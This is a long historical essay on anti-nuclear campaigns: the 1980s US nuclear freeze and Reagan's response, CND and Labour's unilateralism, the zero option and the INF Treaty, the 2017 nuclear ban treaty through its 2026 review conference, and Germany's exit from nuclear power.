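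The new House began debating the freeze in March 1983 and at first rejected attempts to weaken it, one of them by 215 votes to 209, as Papers Past's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reports. But by the time the resolution passed in May, opponents had added a condition that any freeze would lapse if arms reductions did not follow within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Reagan still opposed an immediate freeze but welcomed the amendments in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1983), and both sides claimed victory.

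Less than three weeks later, the House approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads that a freeze would have stopped. Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, and the National Academies record the main votes:

| Date | Decision | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House puts reductions before a freeze | 204 to 202 | Voteview |
| 4 May 1983 | House passes the amended freeze | 278 to 149 | Voteview |
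| 24 May 1983 | House approves MX money | 239 to 186 | Voteview |
| 25 May 1983 | Senate approves MX money | 59 to 39 | Voteview |
| 20 July 1983 | House refuses to remove MX procurement | 207 to 220 | Voteview |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate sets the freeze aside | 58 to 40 | National Academies |

The House has 435 members, so at least about 80 must have voted for both the freeze and the MX in May. For them, voting for the freeze expressed general support for arms control without committing them to oppose any particular weapon.

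Moderates had found other ways to combine new weapons with arms control. A commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser, recommended deploying the MX and developing a small single-warhead missile, which would be a less tempting target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* complained that the commission sometimes put arms control ahead of military needs. Eighteen Republican senators then told Reagan they supported MX flight tests as the first step in a bargain, but were not endorsing all 100 planned missiles. In return they wanted the smaller missile, a new negotiating position and a gradual reduction of both countries' arsenals, according to a press file in the Reagan Library (2024).

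One of these senators, William Cohen, had proposed the "build-down," under which each country would retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. This would reduce the arsenals while allowing modernization, which the freeze would have prohibited. The administration made a detailed version part of its negotiating position. After the Senate set the freeze aside in October 1983, the build-down's sponsors offered it as an amendment so that senators who had opposed the freeze could support an alternative. The Senate voted 84 to 13 to keep the amendment under consideration, on condition that the sponsors then withdraw it.

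The build-down is the clearest case in Congress of a positive radical flank effect, because the freeze created demand for a milder alternative. But the build-down also gave senators a reason not to support the freeze, and they never had to vote on adopting it.

In December 1983 the campaign decided to go beyond resolutions and ask Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new missiles, as long as the Soviet Union also stopped. Members of Congress could no longer support the freeze and also vote for the MX missile. The number of supporters in Congress fell, because much of the freeze's support there had depended on its requiring nothing of them.

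### The White House response

Until the end of 1981 the White House worried more about protests in Europe than about the freeze campaign at home, but the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution changed that. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge." An interagency group that included the Defense and State Departments and the CIA worked to oppose the freeze. Wittner reports in Boston Review that the group's chairman, Robert McFarlane, later told him he had ordered officials to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days.

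Maar's research in the Reagan Library shows that officials also considered imitating the movement. One aide argued that the administration would "win the propaganda battle" if it adopted the language of a freeze. Another advised against mocking supporters, because their beliefs might have strong moral roots. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, found that officials also planned to emphasise abortion to separate Catholic and evangelical supporters from the secular activists who ran the campaign.

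On 11 November 1982, Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the freeze campaign, citing articles in Reader's Digest and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that FBI and CIA officials had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the movement. A declassified FBI report confirmed this in March 1983. Reagan also claimed that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had been the first to propose a freeze, in February 1981, but Forsberg had published the Call ten months earlier.

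The campaign asked both superpowers to freeze their arsenals, but critics still charged that it served Moscow. Soviet support for a freeze strengthened the charge. Brezhnev called for one in May 1982, and his successors proposed one at the United Nations in October 1983, a month after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner.

Reagan's public language had changed well before then. In October 1981 he had said that a limited nuclear war was possible. On 17 April 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." He told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." Internal memos from that spring recommend this kind of reassurance, so the antinuclear movement's influence on his rhetoric is well documented. Some conservatives were dismayed. Terry Dolan, who ran a conservative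 campaign fund, complained in July that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration."

### The opening of the START talks

On 9 May 1982 Reagan announced his proposal for the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, or START, which opened in June. Each side would first cut its ballistic missile warheads by at least a third and keep no more than half of the rest on land.

Santese finds that the speech carried out the recommendations of the interagency group's first meeting. Officials wanted to present the talks as a normal part of government business, but they also wanted to regain control of the nuclear debate. She concludes that public opinion, Congress and allied governments pushed Reagan to announce a proposal before he had completed the build-up he considered necessary. Steven Miller had warned in *Nuclear Arms Control*, written as the freeze debate intensified, that the administration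 might have to enter strategic talks much sooner than it wanted.

The movement probably affected the timing of the talks more than the decision to hold them. According to Maar, the administration had already announced them in the autumn of 1981. The movement also did not get the terms it wanted. The administration's proposal required large cuts in land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union was strongest, and Maar cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis's view that most observers saw it as an attempt to block an agreement. This fits the finding of Amenta and colleagues that protest influences the agenda more than the resulting policy.

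Moderates gained a little more on 31 May, when Reagan promised not to undercut SALT II, a treaty he had strongly criticised. But his government was already observing it in practice.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative as a rival answer

On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. He said it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." SDI offered Americans protection without having to trust the Soviet Union, whose agreement the freeze needed to stop the arms race.

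At least some of SDI's supporters saw it as an answer to the freeze. In July 1982 Edward Teller wrote to Reagan that defensive technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze advocates. Santese points out that Reagan's speech announcing SDI borrowed the movement's language and came two months before a difficult vote on the MX. But the evidence that he announced SDI because of the freeze is circumstantial. Teller's letter is evidence of his own view, not of Reagan's motives, and the speech surprised Secretary of State George Shultz and some of Reagan's other advisers, so it did not simply follow a plan they had all agreed on.

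There is better evidence that SDI hurt the campaign. Activists struggled to organise protests against a research project, and people who wanted an end to the nuclear threat could now support the president. Gallup asked about the freeze for the last time in September 1984, then asked about SDI instead.

The campaign had other setbacks. Media coverage had fallen sharply after 1983, and the attack on the airliner had increased distrust of Moscow. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 of the 50 states. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, the test-ban group of the 1950s.

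### Did the freeze change policy?

Wittner argues that the movement forced Reagan to negotiate by frightening the administration and making Congress reluctant to pay for new weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also argues that protest influenced American arms control policy. Their case is strongest when it comes to the movement's effect on Congress. McFarlane said that to get money for weapons "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name," and Shultz gave Reagan a similar warning after the 1984 election.

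But Wittner's account gives the freeze too much credit for some of these events. He notes that Congress eventually paid for only 50 MX missiles, but members also objected that the administration had nowhere safe to put them. In March 1982 a Senate subcommittee voted 9 to 0 to withhold production money until the administration decided where to base the missiles, and Lowenthal and Freedman describe this opposition as unrelated to the freeze. The timing also weakens Wittner's account, because the movement was strongest in 1982 and 1983, while the main treaties came in 1987 and later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow.

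Historians' methods contribute to the disagreement. In her earlier thesis, *Tra pacifismo e ambientalismo* (2014), Santese argues that Cold War historians pay too little attention to protest, while historians of peace movements tend to exaggerate its effects. She adds that people involved in the freeze campaign wrote most of its histories, and that Wittner was himself a peace activist.

Timmon Wallis, a disarmament campaigner, sees no change in American nuclear weapons policy between 1981 and 1984, but he overlooks the opening of START. In *How Boycott and Divestment Campaigns Helped Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, he gives more credit to later boycotts of weapons companies and to cities that refused to do business with them. That explanation fits the date of the 1987 treaty better, but he concedes that there is no direct evidence of how these measures affected the industry. Peterson likewise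 thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit, because the White House treated the freeze as a threat to Reagan's re-election and not as a serious policy proposal. But a government can change its policy to avoid losing an election, and Peterson describes SDI as partly a response to the freeze.

Other historians credit Reagan's own beliefs. As an actor in 1945, he had belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, and he continued to hope they would be eliminated. This helps to explain why he pursued disarmament further than many of his advisers wanted, but not why he waited until the spring of 1982 to reassure the public, or why he did so just as his staff were planning a response to the freeze. A remark he made to Shultz in the autumn of 1983 suggests that both conviction and pressure mattered. He said that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue,"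 perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

President George H. W. Bush credited the build-up, saying in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd." American strength may have made agreements more attractive to Moscow, but Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that it had intimidated them. Shultz said domestic politics had prevented the United States from keeping pace in building these weapons, and that this was a reason to negotiate. The build-up also does little to explain the change in Reagan's rhetoric at home.

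Another interpretation, associated with the political scientist David Meyer, is that political institutions absorbed the movement. Maar's evidence supports this. Politicians used the freeze to win votes, weakened the resolution and then funded the MX, while the campaign tied itself to a Democratic Party that was lukewarm about the proposal. A complete stop had seemed respectable because it was simple and required no immediate sacrifice from either country. The same qualities made it easy for politicians to endorse without acting on it. But absorption does not explain why the White House fought even a non-binding resolution so hard. McFarlane said officials feared the movement could undermine support in Congress for new weapons and lead to Reagan's defeat in the 1984 election.

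## Nuclear abolition, from unilateral disarmament to the 2017 ban treaty

A freeze would have left every existing warhead in place. Other campaigns sought to remove nuclear weapons from Britain, then medium-range missiles from Europe, and eventually all nuclear weapons everywhere. Britain's Labour Party adopted the demand for British disarmament and lost two elections. President Reagan adopted the demand on medium-range missiles, partly to undercut the campaigners who had made it, and later signed a treaty that met it. More than half the world's countries, none of them nuclear-armed, have now signed or joined a treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely.

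### CND and the Labour Party

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in London in February 1958, with the philosopher Bertrand Russell as its president. It wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons unilaterally. Many of its leaders hoped to achieve this through the Labour Party. In October 1960 Labour's conference voted for unilateral disarmament against the wishes of the party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, but reversed the decision a year later. CND shrank after the test ban treaty of 1963, as the American campaign did.

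The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) revived after December 1979, when NATO decided to base 572 new American missiles in Western Europe, including 160 cruise missiles in Britain. The British government also planned to replace its Polaris submarine missiles with a more powerful system, Trident. CND's national membership grew from about 4,000 in 1979 to about 100,000 by the mid-1980s.

Michael Foot, a veteran CND supporter, became Labour leader in November 1980. The party's 1983 manifesto promised to cancel Trident, refuse the cruise missiles and carry out a "non-nuclear defence policy" within one parliament, while staying in NATO. The wording hid a disagreement over Polaris, which the manifesto also said Labour would include in disarmament talks. Denis Healey, the deputy leader, suggested that Britain might keep Polaris if the Soviet Union offered too little in return. During the campaign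 James Callaghan, the last Labour prime minister, publicly opposed giving up Polaris unilaterally.

Labour's multilateralists, who wanted to reduce nuclear weapons by negotiation, were closer to public opinion than its unilateralists. In the first British Social Attitudes survey, in 1983, only about a fifth of respondents wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons while trying to persuade others to do the same. About three quarters wanted to keep them until others agreed to reductions. But several polls early that year found majorities against cruise missiles and Trident. Labour could have campaigned against the new weapons alone, but it chose the less popular demand for unilateral disarmament.

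### What unilateralism cost Labour

| Election | Labour's policy on British nuclear weapons | Labour's share of the vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Keep Polaris | 36.9% | 269 |
| 1983 | Non-nuclear defence within one parliament | 27.6% | 209 |
| 1987 | Decommission Polaris and cancel Trident | 30.8% | 229 |
| 1992 | Keep the weapons until negotiations succeed | 34.4% | 271 |

The policy clearly did Labour some damage. In a Gallup survey for the BBC at the 1983 election, 38 percent of voters named defence as one of the two issues that mattered most to them, up from almost none in 1979. But 72 percent named unemployment, on which Labour was stronger. In 1987 the Conservatives ran a poster of a soldier with his hands up, captioned "Labour's policy on arms", and about a third of voters again named defence.

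But Labour had also split. Four former Labour cabinet ministers founded the Social Democratic Party (SDP) in March 1981, and 28 Labour MPs eventually joined it. In 1983 the SDP's alliance with the Liberals won 25.4 percent of the vote, only two points less than Labour. The Conservative share fell slightly from 1979, so Labour lost ground mostly to the Alliance.

The split and the policy are hard to separate, since unilateralism was one reason for the split. Party members had booed David Owen, one of the SDP's founders, when he argued against it at a special conference in 1980. The founders also objected to Labour's plan to leave the European Community and to its new method of choosing a leader, and the new method was the immediate trigger. The timing suggests that unilateralism alone did limited harm. Labour's conference endorsed it again in October 1980, and the party still polled well over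 40 percent that winter. Its support collapsed during 1981, as the SDP formed and Labour's left and right fought over the deputy leadership. However, voters may not have noticed the defence policy until the Conservatives campaigned against it.

The Falklands war of 1982 explains Labour's collapse less well, though it may have helped the Conservatives avoid a collapse of their own. Sanders, Ward, Marsh and Fletcher (1987) estimated in *Government Popularity and the Falklands War* that the war added about three points to Conservative support for only a few months, and they credited most of the government's recovery to the economy. Other researchers have found a larger and more lasting effect.

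Surveys about defence may also understate the electoral damage from unilateralism. Heath, Jowell and Curtice, who ran the 1983 British Election Study, argued in *How Britain Votes* (1985) that voters respond to a party's general character more than to its detailed policies. If so, the policy could have hurt Labour by making it look extreme or divided, even to voters who never thought about Polaris.

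Labour gained three points in 1987 with much the same unilateralist policy, and nearly four more in 1992 after dropping it, but lost both elections. Unilateralism therefore probably accounted for only a few of the nine points the party lost in 1983. A few more points would not have changed who governed, since the Conservatives led by 15 points in 1983 and 11 in 1987.

Labour's leaders nonetheless concluded that they could not win an election with a policy of unilateral disarmament. Neil Kinnock, who had succeeded Foot and was himself a unilateralist, told the party's executive in 1989 that he would not argue again for giving up the weapons in return for nothing. The conference agreed to the change that autumn. Trident entered service in 1994, and later Labour governments kept it. Even under Jeremy Corbyn, a CND vice-president, the party's 2017 manifesto supported renewing it.

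Labour's experience differs from an ordinary flank effect, in which a party looks moderate beside a more radical group. The effect depends on the party keeping its distance from the group, and Labour had adopted CND's demand. If any party benefited from the contrast, it was probably the Alliance.

### How a slogan became the zero option

The missiles NATO planned to deploy were a response to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach any city in Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy its missiles from late 1983 and, in the meantime, to offer to negotiate limits on both sides. Social democratic leaders such as the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, supported both parts of the decision. The protesters, many of them from Schmidt's own party, wanted no missiles at all. Their banners read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20", the Pershing being the faster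 of the two American missiles. Their demand applied to both sides, unlike CND's demand that Britain disarm alone.

At first the Reagan administration did not want to negotiate. According to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, the national security adviser, Richard Allen, objected to European "blackmail", while Secretary of State Alexander Haig argued that the allies needed talks. After Schmidt visited in May 1981, Reagan committed to both parts of the NATO decision.

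Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who distrusted arms control, then proposed what became known as the zero option. The United States would promise not to deploy its missiles, which it had not yet built, if the Soviet Union scrapped all its medium-range missiles in Europe and Asia, about 1,100 in total. Haig called the idea "not negotiable". Perle recalled that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, by contrast, "was afraid that the Soviets would accept it."

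Reagan announced the zero option on 18 November 1981, at an hour chosen to reach the largest European audience. That evening Richard Burt of the State Department told Mary Kaldor, a leader of the group European Nuclear Disarmament, "We got the idea of the 'zero option' from your banners". He chuckled as he said it, so the remark is weak evidence of where Perle's proposal came from. German Social Democrats had already been discussing a "zero solution".

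There is much better evidence that the protests were a reason for adopting the zero option. Reagan wrote that the proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", and his counsellor Edwin Meese said it was useful for defusing antinuclear feeling. Officials disagree about whether it was also meant to fail. Thomas Graham, of the government's arms control agency, called it "a formula for stalemate" that would let the deployment go ahead, and a senior CIA official gave a similar account. Others denied this, according to Boston Review. But the directive that made the zero option official policy gave American negotiators no fallback position, which fits Graham's account better.

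### The INF Treaty

The zero option did not stop the protests, and allied governments pressed for a proposal Moscow might accept. In 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, privately suggested to his Soviet counterpart that the United States could give up the Pershings if the Soviet Union kept fewer SS-20s. Neither government took up the idea. By March 1983 Secretary of State George Shultz had persuaded Reagan to shelve the zero option and propose equal numbers of missiles on both sides instead. Pressure from the movement had thus pushed the administration from the movement's own demand towards a compromise.

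The compromise failed too. The first American missiles arrived in Britain and West Germany in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. The Dutch government doubted it could win a vote in parliament and put off its decision until 1985, but the movement had failed to stop the deployment it had organised against.

Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow in March 1985. Some of his ideas had circulated among Western peace researchers and social democrats for years, including "common security", the principle that neither side can be safe while the other feels threatened. A commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme had popularised the idea in 1982, and Georgi Arbatov, a member of the commission, became an adviser to Gorbachev. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000.

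Gorbachev also insisted at first that any agreement on medium-range missiles must include limits on Reagan's missile defence programme. At a forum in Moscow in February 1987, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, urged him to separate the two. Gorbachev did so at the end of the month. According to notes that Boston Review cites, he told the Politburo that this would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world."

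Western leaders now had to accept their own proposal. Margaret Thatcher admitted she had gone along with the zero option "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept", and the West German government also objected. Shultz thought backing out after promising for years to eliminate the missiles would be "political dynamite". Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited missile.

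Wittner gives a worldwide citizens' campaign the main credit for this and other disarmament agreements. NATO's supporters reply that Moscow agreed to zero only after NATO deployed the missiles the movement had tried to stop. Their argument is strong. In 1981 the United States was offering to trade missiles it did not yet have, and by 1987 it had Pershings that could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes. If the protesters had stopped the deployment in 1983, the West would have had much less to offer.

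However, deployment does not fully explain the timing, because Gorbachev's predecessors faced the same missiles and reached no agreement, although they accepted new talks in January 1985. It also does not explain why the two sides agreed on zero when both had considered equal, lower numbers. Gorbachev's decisions best explain why there was a treaty in 1987, and the deployment gave him a reason to want one. The movement's most distinctive contribution was probably to the treaty's terms. Without the protests, Reagan would have had less reason to propose zero in 1981, and Western governments could have rejected it more easily in 1987.

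Many activists did not see the treaty as a victory. Cortright, who attended a conference the German Greens held on it in 1987, found them "unexpectedly glum". They had judged themselves by the deployment and decided they had failed. He told them to claim the treaty as their own.

### The humanitarian case for a ban

CND and the missile protesters had tried to change the policies of governments that had nuclear weapons or were about to host them. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition founded in 2007, instead asked governments without nuclear weapons to outlaw them first. Campaigners had won treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008 in a similar way, without waiting for the largest military powers.

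ICAN's strategy depended on stigma, as did the campaign in the same decade to persuade investors to sell their oil shares. ICAN hoped to create a norm against possessing nuclear weapons that would eventually affect even states that rejected the treaty. Its campaigners therefore talked less about the balance of forces and more about what the weapons do to people. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, or *hibakusha*, had testified to this for decades. *Japanese Non-State Actors' Under-Recognised Contributions to the International Anti-Nuclear Weapons Movement* (2022) credits their organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, and a Japanese lawyers' association with helping the "Humanitarian Initiative" of the 2010s succeed. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the effects of nuclear explosions in 2013 and 2014, and a majority of the world's governments came to support negotiations on a ban.

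On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. The treaty came into force in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it.

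None of the 122 countries that voted for the 2017 ban treaty had nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's for protection (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020, *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). The United States pressed Japan to stay out. Japanese diplomats attended the opening of the negotiations, denounced them and left.

### How firm is public support?

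The same three researchers ran matching experiments in Japan and the United States to see whether a government could turn its citizens against the treaty. Everyone first read a paragraph explaining it. One group then said whether their country should join. Each of the other four groups first read one argument against joining:

- The treaty would weaken the nuclear protection the country relied on.
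- It was a weak institution with no effective way to verify disarmament.
- It could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).
- Most other people in the survey opposed it (this was untrue, and the Japanese participants learned so afterwards).

In a survey of 1,333 people in Japan, 75 percent of those who read no argument wanted the country to join the treaty and 17.7 percent did not. None of the arguments made a significant difference, and support was between 72 and 75 percent in every group. The survey began on 9 August 2019, the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, and the timing may have raised support and made people harder to persuade. A poll by the broadcaster NHK that year found 65.9 percent in favour.

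Americans were easier to persuade. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, surveyed 1,219 of them. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis, found no errors that undermined it and reported the size of each effect:

| Argument against joining | Change in American support, in percentage points |
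|---|---|
| Weak verification and enforcement | −19.1 |
| National security | −17.0 |
| Most others oppose it | −10.4 |
| Harm to the NPT | −8.4 |

The margins of error are about nine points either way, so the first two effects are clear and the last is borderline. Among Americans who read no argument, 72 percent of women and 58 percent of men supported joining. Either of the two strongest arguments was enough to bring support below half. But the arguments had little effect on general opposition to nuclear weapons. Many Americans seem to like the goal but can easily be put off this way of reaching it, a problem the freeze also faced. Herzog and colleagues conclude that majority support for immediate disarmament is "far from assured".

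These experiments test how well a maximalist demand withstands criticism, but not whether it makes smaller measures more acceptable, because nobody was asked to rate a milder alternative. Participants also heard only one side's case after the opening description, whereas in a real campaign ICAN would respond.

Even firm public support has not changed Japanese policy. According to APLN's *Grappling with the TPNW*, 71 percent of the Japanese public favoured joining the treaty in 2021, but only 28 percent of members of parliament did.

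### Does the ban weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Under the NPT of 1968, most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, while five powers may keep theirs for the time being but must negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. Opponents of the ban say it competes with this bargain, divides the NPT's members, offers no credible way to check that a country has disarmed, and distracts from smaller steps that nuclear powers might accept. Supporters reply that the ban carries out the NPT's disarmament promise, which the nuclear powers have neglected, and that it adds to non-nuclear states' obligations without removing any.

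The objection about verification has some force, because the treaty leaves the details to be worked out later. *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (Kawasaki, 2026), a preview of the treaty's first review conference, lists the choice of institutions and technology for verifying disarmament among the questions members are still discussing. This gap is less of a problem while no nuclear-armed state wants to join.

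There is little sign that the ban has damaged the NPT. NPT members failed to agree on a final document at their review conferences in 2015, 2022 and 2026, but the first failure came two years before the ban existed, over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, Russia blocked agreement because of references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major cause of the failure in May 2026 was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence and Iran refused to accept it.

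It is equally hard to show that the ban has strengthened the NPT. Supporters hoped it would press the nuclear powers to disarm, but since 2017 those powers have modernized their arsenals and in some cases enlarged them.

### The position in late 2026

The ban treaty now has 75 parties, and another 26 countries have signed but not ratified it. Its first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), though 46 countries outside the treaty sent observers.

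*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the parties adopted a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". They also agreed on a UN programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with offers of help. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) notes that they put off creating a trust fund, so long-term financing is still unsettled.

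ICAN's head, Melissa Parke, said the conference had already influenced nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests a week earlier, and France had just expanded compensation for victims of its own tests. Only the timing connects these decisions to the conference, and test veterans had campaigned for decades before it. If she is right, the treaty's first effects on nuclear-armed states concern the victims of past tests rather than the states' current weapons.

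New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The president of the UN General Assembly told the ban treaty's conference that this left no binding limits on strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked.

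The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that there were still no negotiations by December. President Trump had turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits. On 19 November he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated Reagan's 1982 statement that a nuclear war must never be fought. The Arms Control Association, which has long favoured negotiated limits, wants the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces.

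## Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany shut its last three nuclear reactors on 15 April 2023, 48 years after protesters occupied a planned reactor site at Wyhl in the Rhine valley. The campaigners demanded a complete end to nuclear power and, unlike the movements for a test ban or a freeze, eventually won a law requiring it. But according to the best-known economic study of the closures, they did far more harm than good, because coal-fired power stations replaced much of the lost nuclear power.

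### Protest at the building sites

In the early 1970s every party in the West German parliament supported nuclear power. The first opponents of the plant planned at Wyhl were mostly farmers and wine-growers, who feared that steam from the cooling towers would shade their vines. They occupied the site in February 1975, the day after construction began. The police removed them two days later, but on 23 February about 28,000 people gathered there and some retook the site. Protesters stayed for about eight months while other opponents went to court, and the state government eventually gave up the project.

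In February 1981, about 100,000 people defied a ban to march against the planned reactor at Brokdorf, on the Elbe near Hamburg. The authorities did not give in, and the utilities finished the reactor, which ran from 1986 to 2021. At Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where the industry wanted a plant to reprocess spent fuel, police helicopters dropped tear gas on protesters in 1986. The companies abandoned the plant in 1989 because reprocessing in France was cheaper, though years of protest had added to the plant's cost and delays.

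Protesters stopped some projects but never closed a working reactor. West German utilities ordered no new reactors after the early 1980s, partly because electricity demand had grown more slowly than they expected.

The demand had meanwhile grown from stopping one reactor to closing them all. The Greens, founded in 1980 by people from the anti-nuclear and other protest movements, entered the Bundestag in 1983 and called for an immediate exit. The Social Democrats (SPD), who had built many of the reactors while in government, changed their minds after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 spread radioactive fallout over southern Germany. That August the party voted to end nuclear power within ten years, which made it the Greens' moderate ally. But the SPD was in opposition until 1998, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government kept the reactors running and allowed new ones to open.

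### How "immediate exit" became a schedule

The SPD and the Greens formed a coalition in 1998 and promised an irreversible exit from nuclear power. The Greens had only 47 of the 669 seats, but the SPD needed them for a majority. The government could have faced large compensation claims if it had closed every reactor at once, so it negotiated with the four utilities that owned them. The two sides reached an agreement in June 2000, which became law in April 2002.

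The law banned new reactors and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years. A reactor had to close once it had used up its allowance. Owners could transfer allowances from older reactors to newer ones, so the law set no closing dates, but the government expected the last reactor to close in about 2022.

The utilities gained two decades of fairly secure operation. The SPD got the gradual exit it wanted, although over a longer period than it had proposed in 1986. The Greens stayed in government, and about two thirds of the delegates at a party conference supported the agreement, but the party lost much of the movement's trust. Many campaigners saw the agreement as a guarantee for the industry, and in 2001 the Green environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told party members not to join blockades of nuclear waste shipments.

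Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU) began governing with the Free Democrats, a pro-business party, in 2009. The next year the coalition extended the reactors' lives by eight to 14 years, despite large demonstrations. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. Within four days Merkel had suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors offline.

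*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) cites an estimate that 250,000 people protested across Germany in the weeks after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. On 27 March the CDU lost power in Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, and the Greens soon had their first state premier. A dispute over a railway station in Stuttgart had also helped the Greens. In June the Bundestag passed a new exit law by 513 votes to 79. The Left Party opposed the law, partly because it wanted a faster exit.

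| Decision | Effect |
|---|---|
| 2002 law | No new reactors, and the last one expected to close around 2022 |
| 2010 extension | Last closures postponed to the 2030s |
| 2011 law | Eight reactors closed at once, and the other nine by fixed dates up to the end of 2022 |
| 2022 amendment | Last three reactors kept open until 15 April 2023 |

The 2011 law replaced most of the old system's flexibility with fixed dates, which made the exit harder to delay but led to the compensation claims that the 2002 law had avoided. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion for lost production rights and wasted investments. The final delay came after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Greens wanted to keep only two reactors in reserve and the Free Democrats wanted to run all three into 2024, so Chancellor Olaf Scholz imposed a compromise.

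### Movement, party, accident and renewables

The SPD came out in favor of a nuclear exit within a few months of Chernobyl, but no government adopted that policy until 12 years later, when the Greens joined the governing coalition. The Greens' presence in government therefore explains the first exit law better than public alarm over the accident does.

The Fukushima accident influenced Germany's 2011 decision more than the anti-nuclear movement did. Demonstrators had failed to stop the extension of reactor lifetimes a few months earlier, and Merkel reversed it within days of the accident. But the movement and the 2002 phase-out law had shaped her options. She could return to an existing schedule, voters already had an anti-nuclear party to turn to if she refused, and campaigners could organize large protests quickly.

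Subsidies for renewable energy helped make the exit look practical. From 2000, a law guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price for 20 years, and the renewable share of German electricity consumption rose from about 6 percent that year to 17 percent in 2010. Renewables could not yet fully replace nuclear power, which still supplied around a quarter of electricity. *Green governments* (2020), a study of Green-led government in Baden-Württemberg, argues that Germany could manage the sudden closures because it was well connected to its neighbours' electricity markets.

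Other countries responded differently to Fukushima. In Switzerland, protesters had also occupied a reactor site in 1975, at Kaiseraugst, and that reactor was also never built. After Fukushima, the Swiss government decided not to replace its reactors, but in 2016, 54 percent of voters rejected a Green proposal to close them by fixed dates. At the time of the vote, the Swiss Greens had never held a seat in the national government, and five years had passed since Fukushima.

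France kept nearly all its reactors, which supplied about three quarters of its electricity and so would have been much harder to replace than Germany's. Britain went ahead with plans for new ones. Even Japan, which shut down all its reactors after the accident, began restarting some in 2015.

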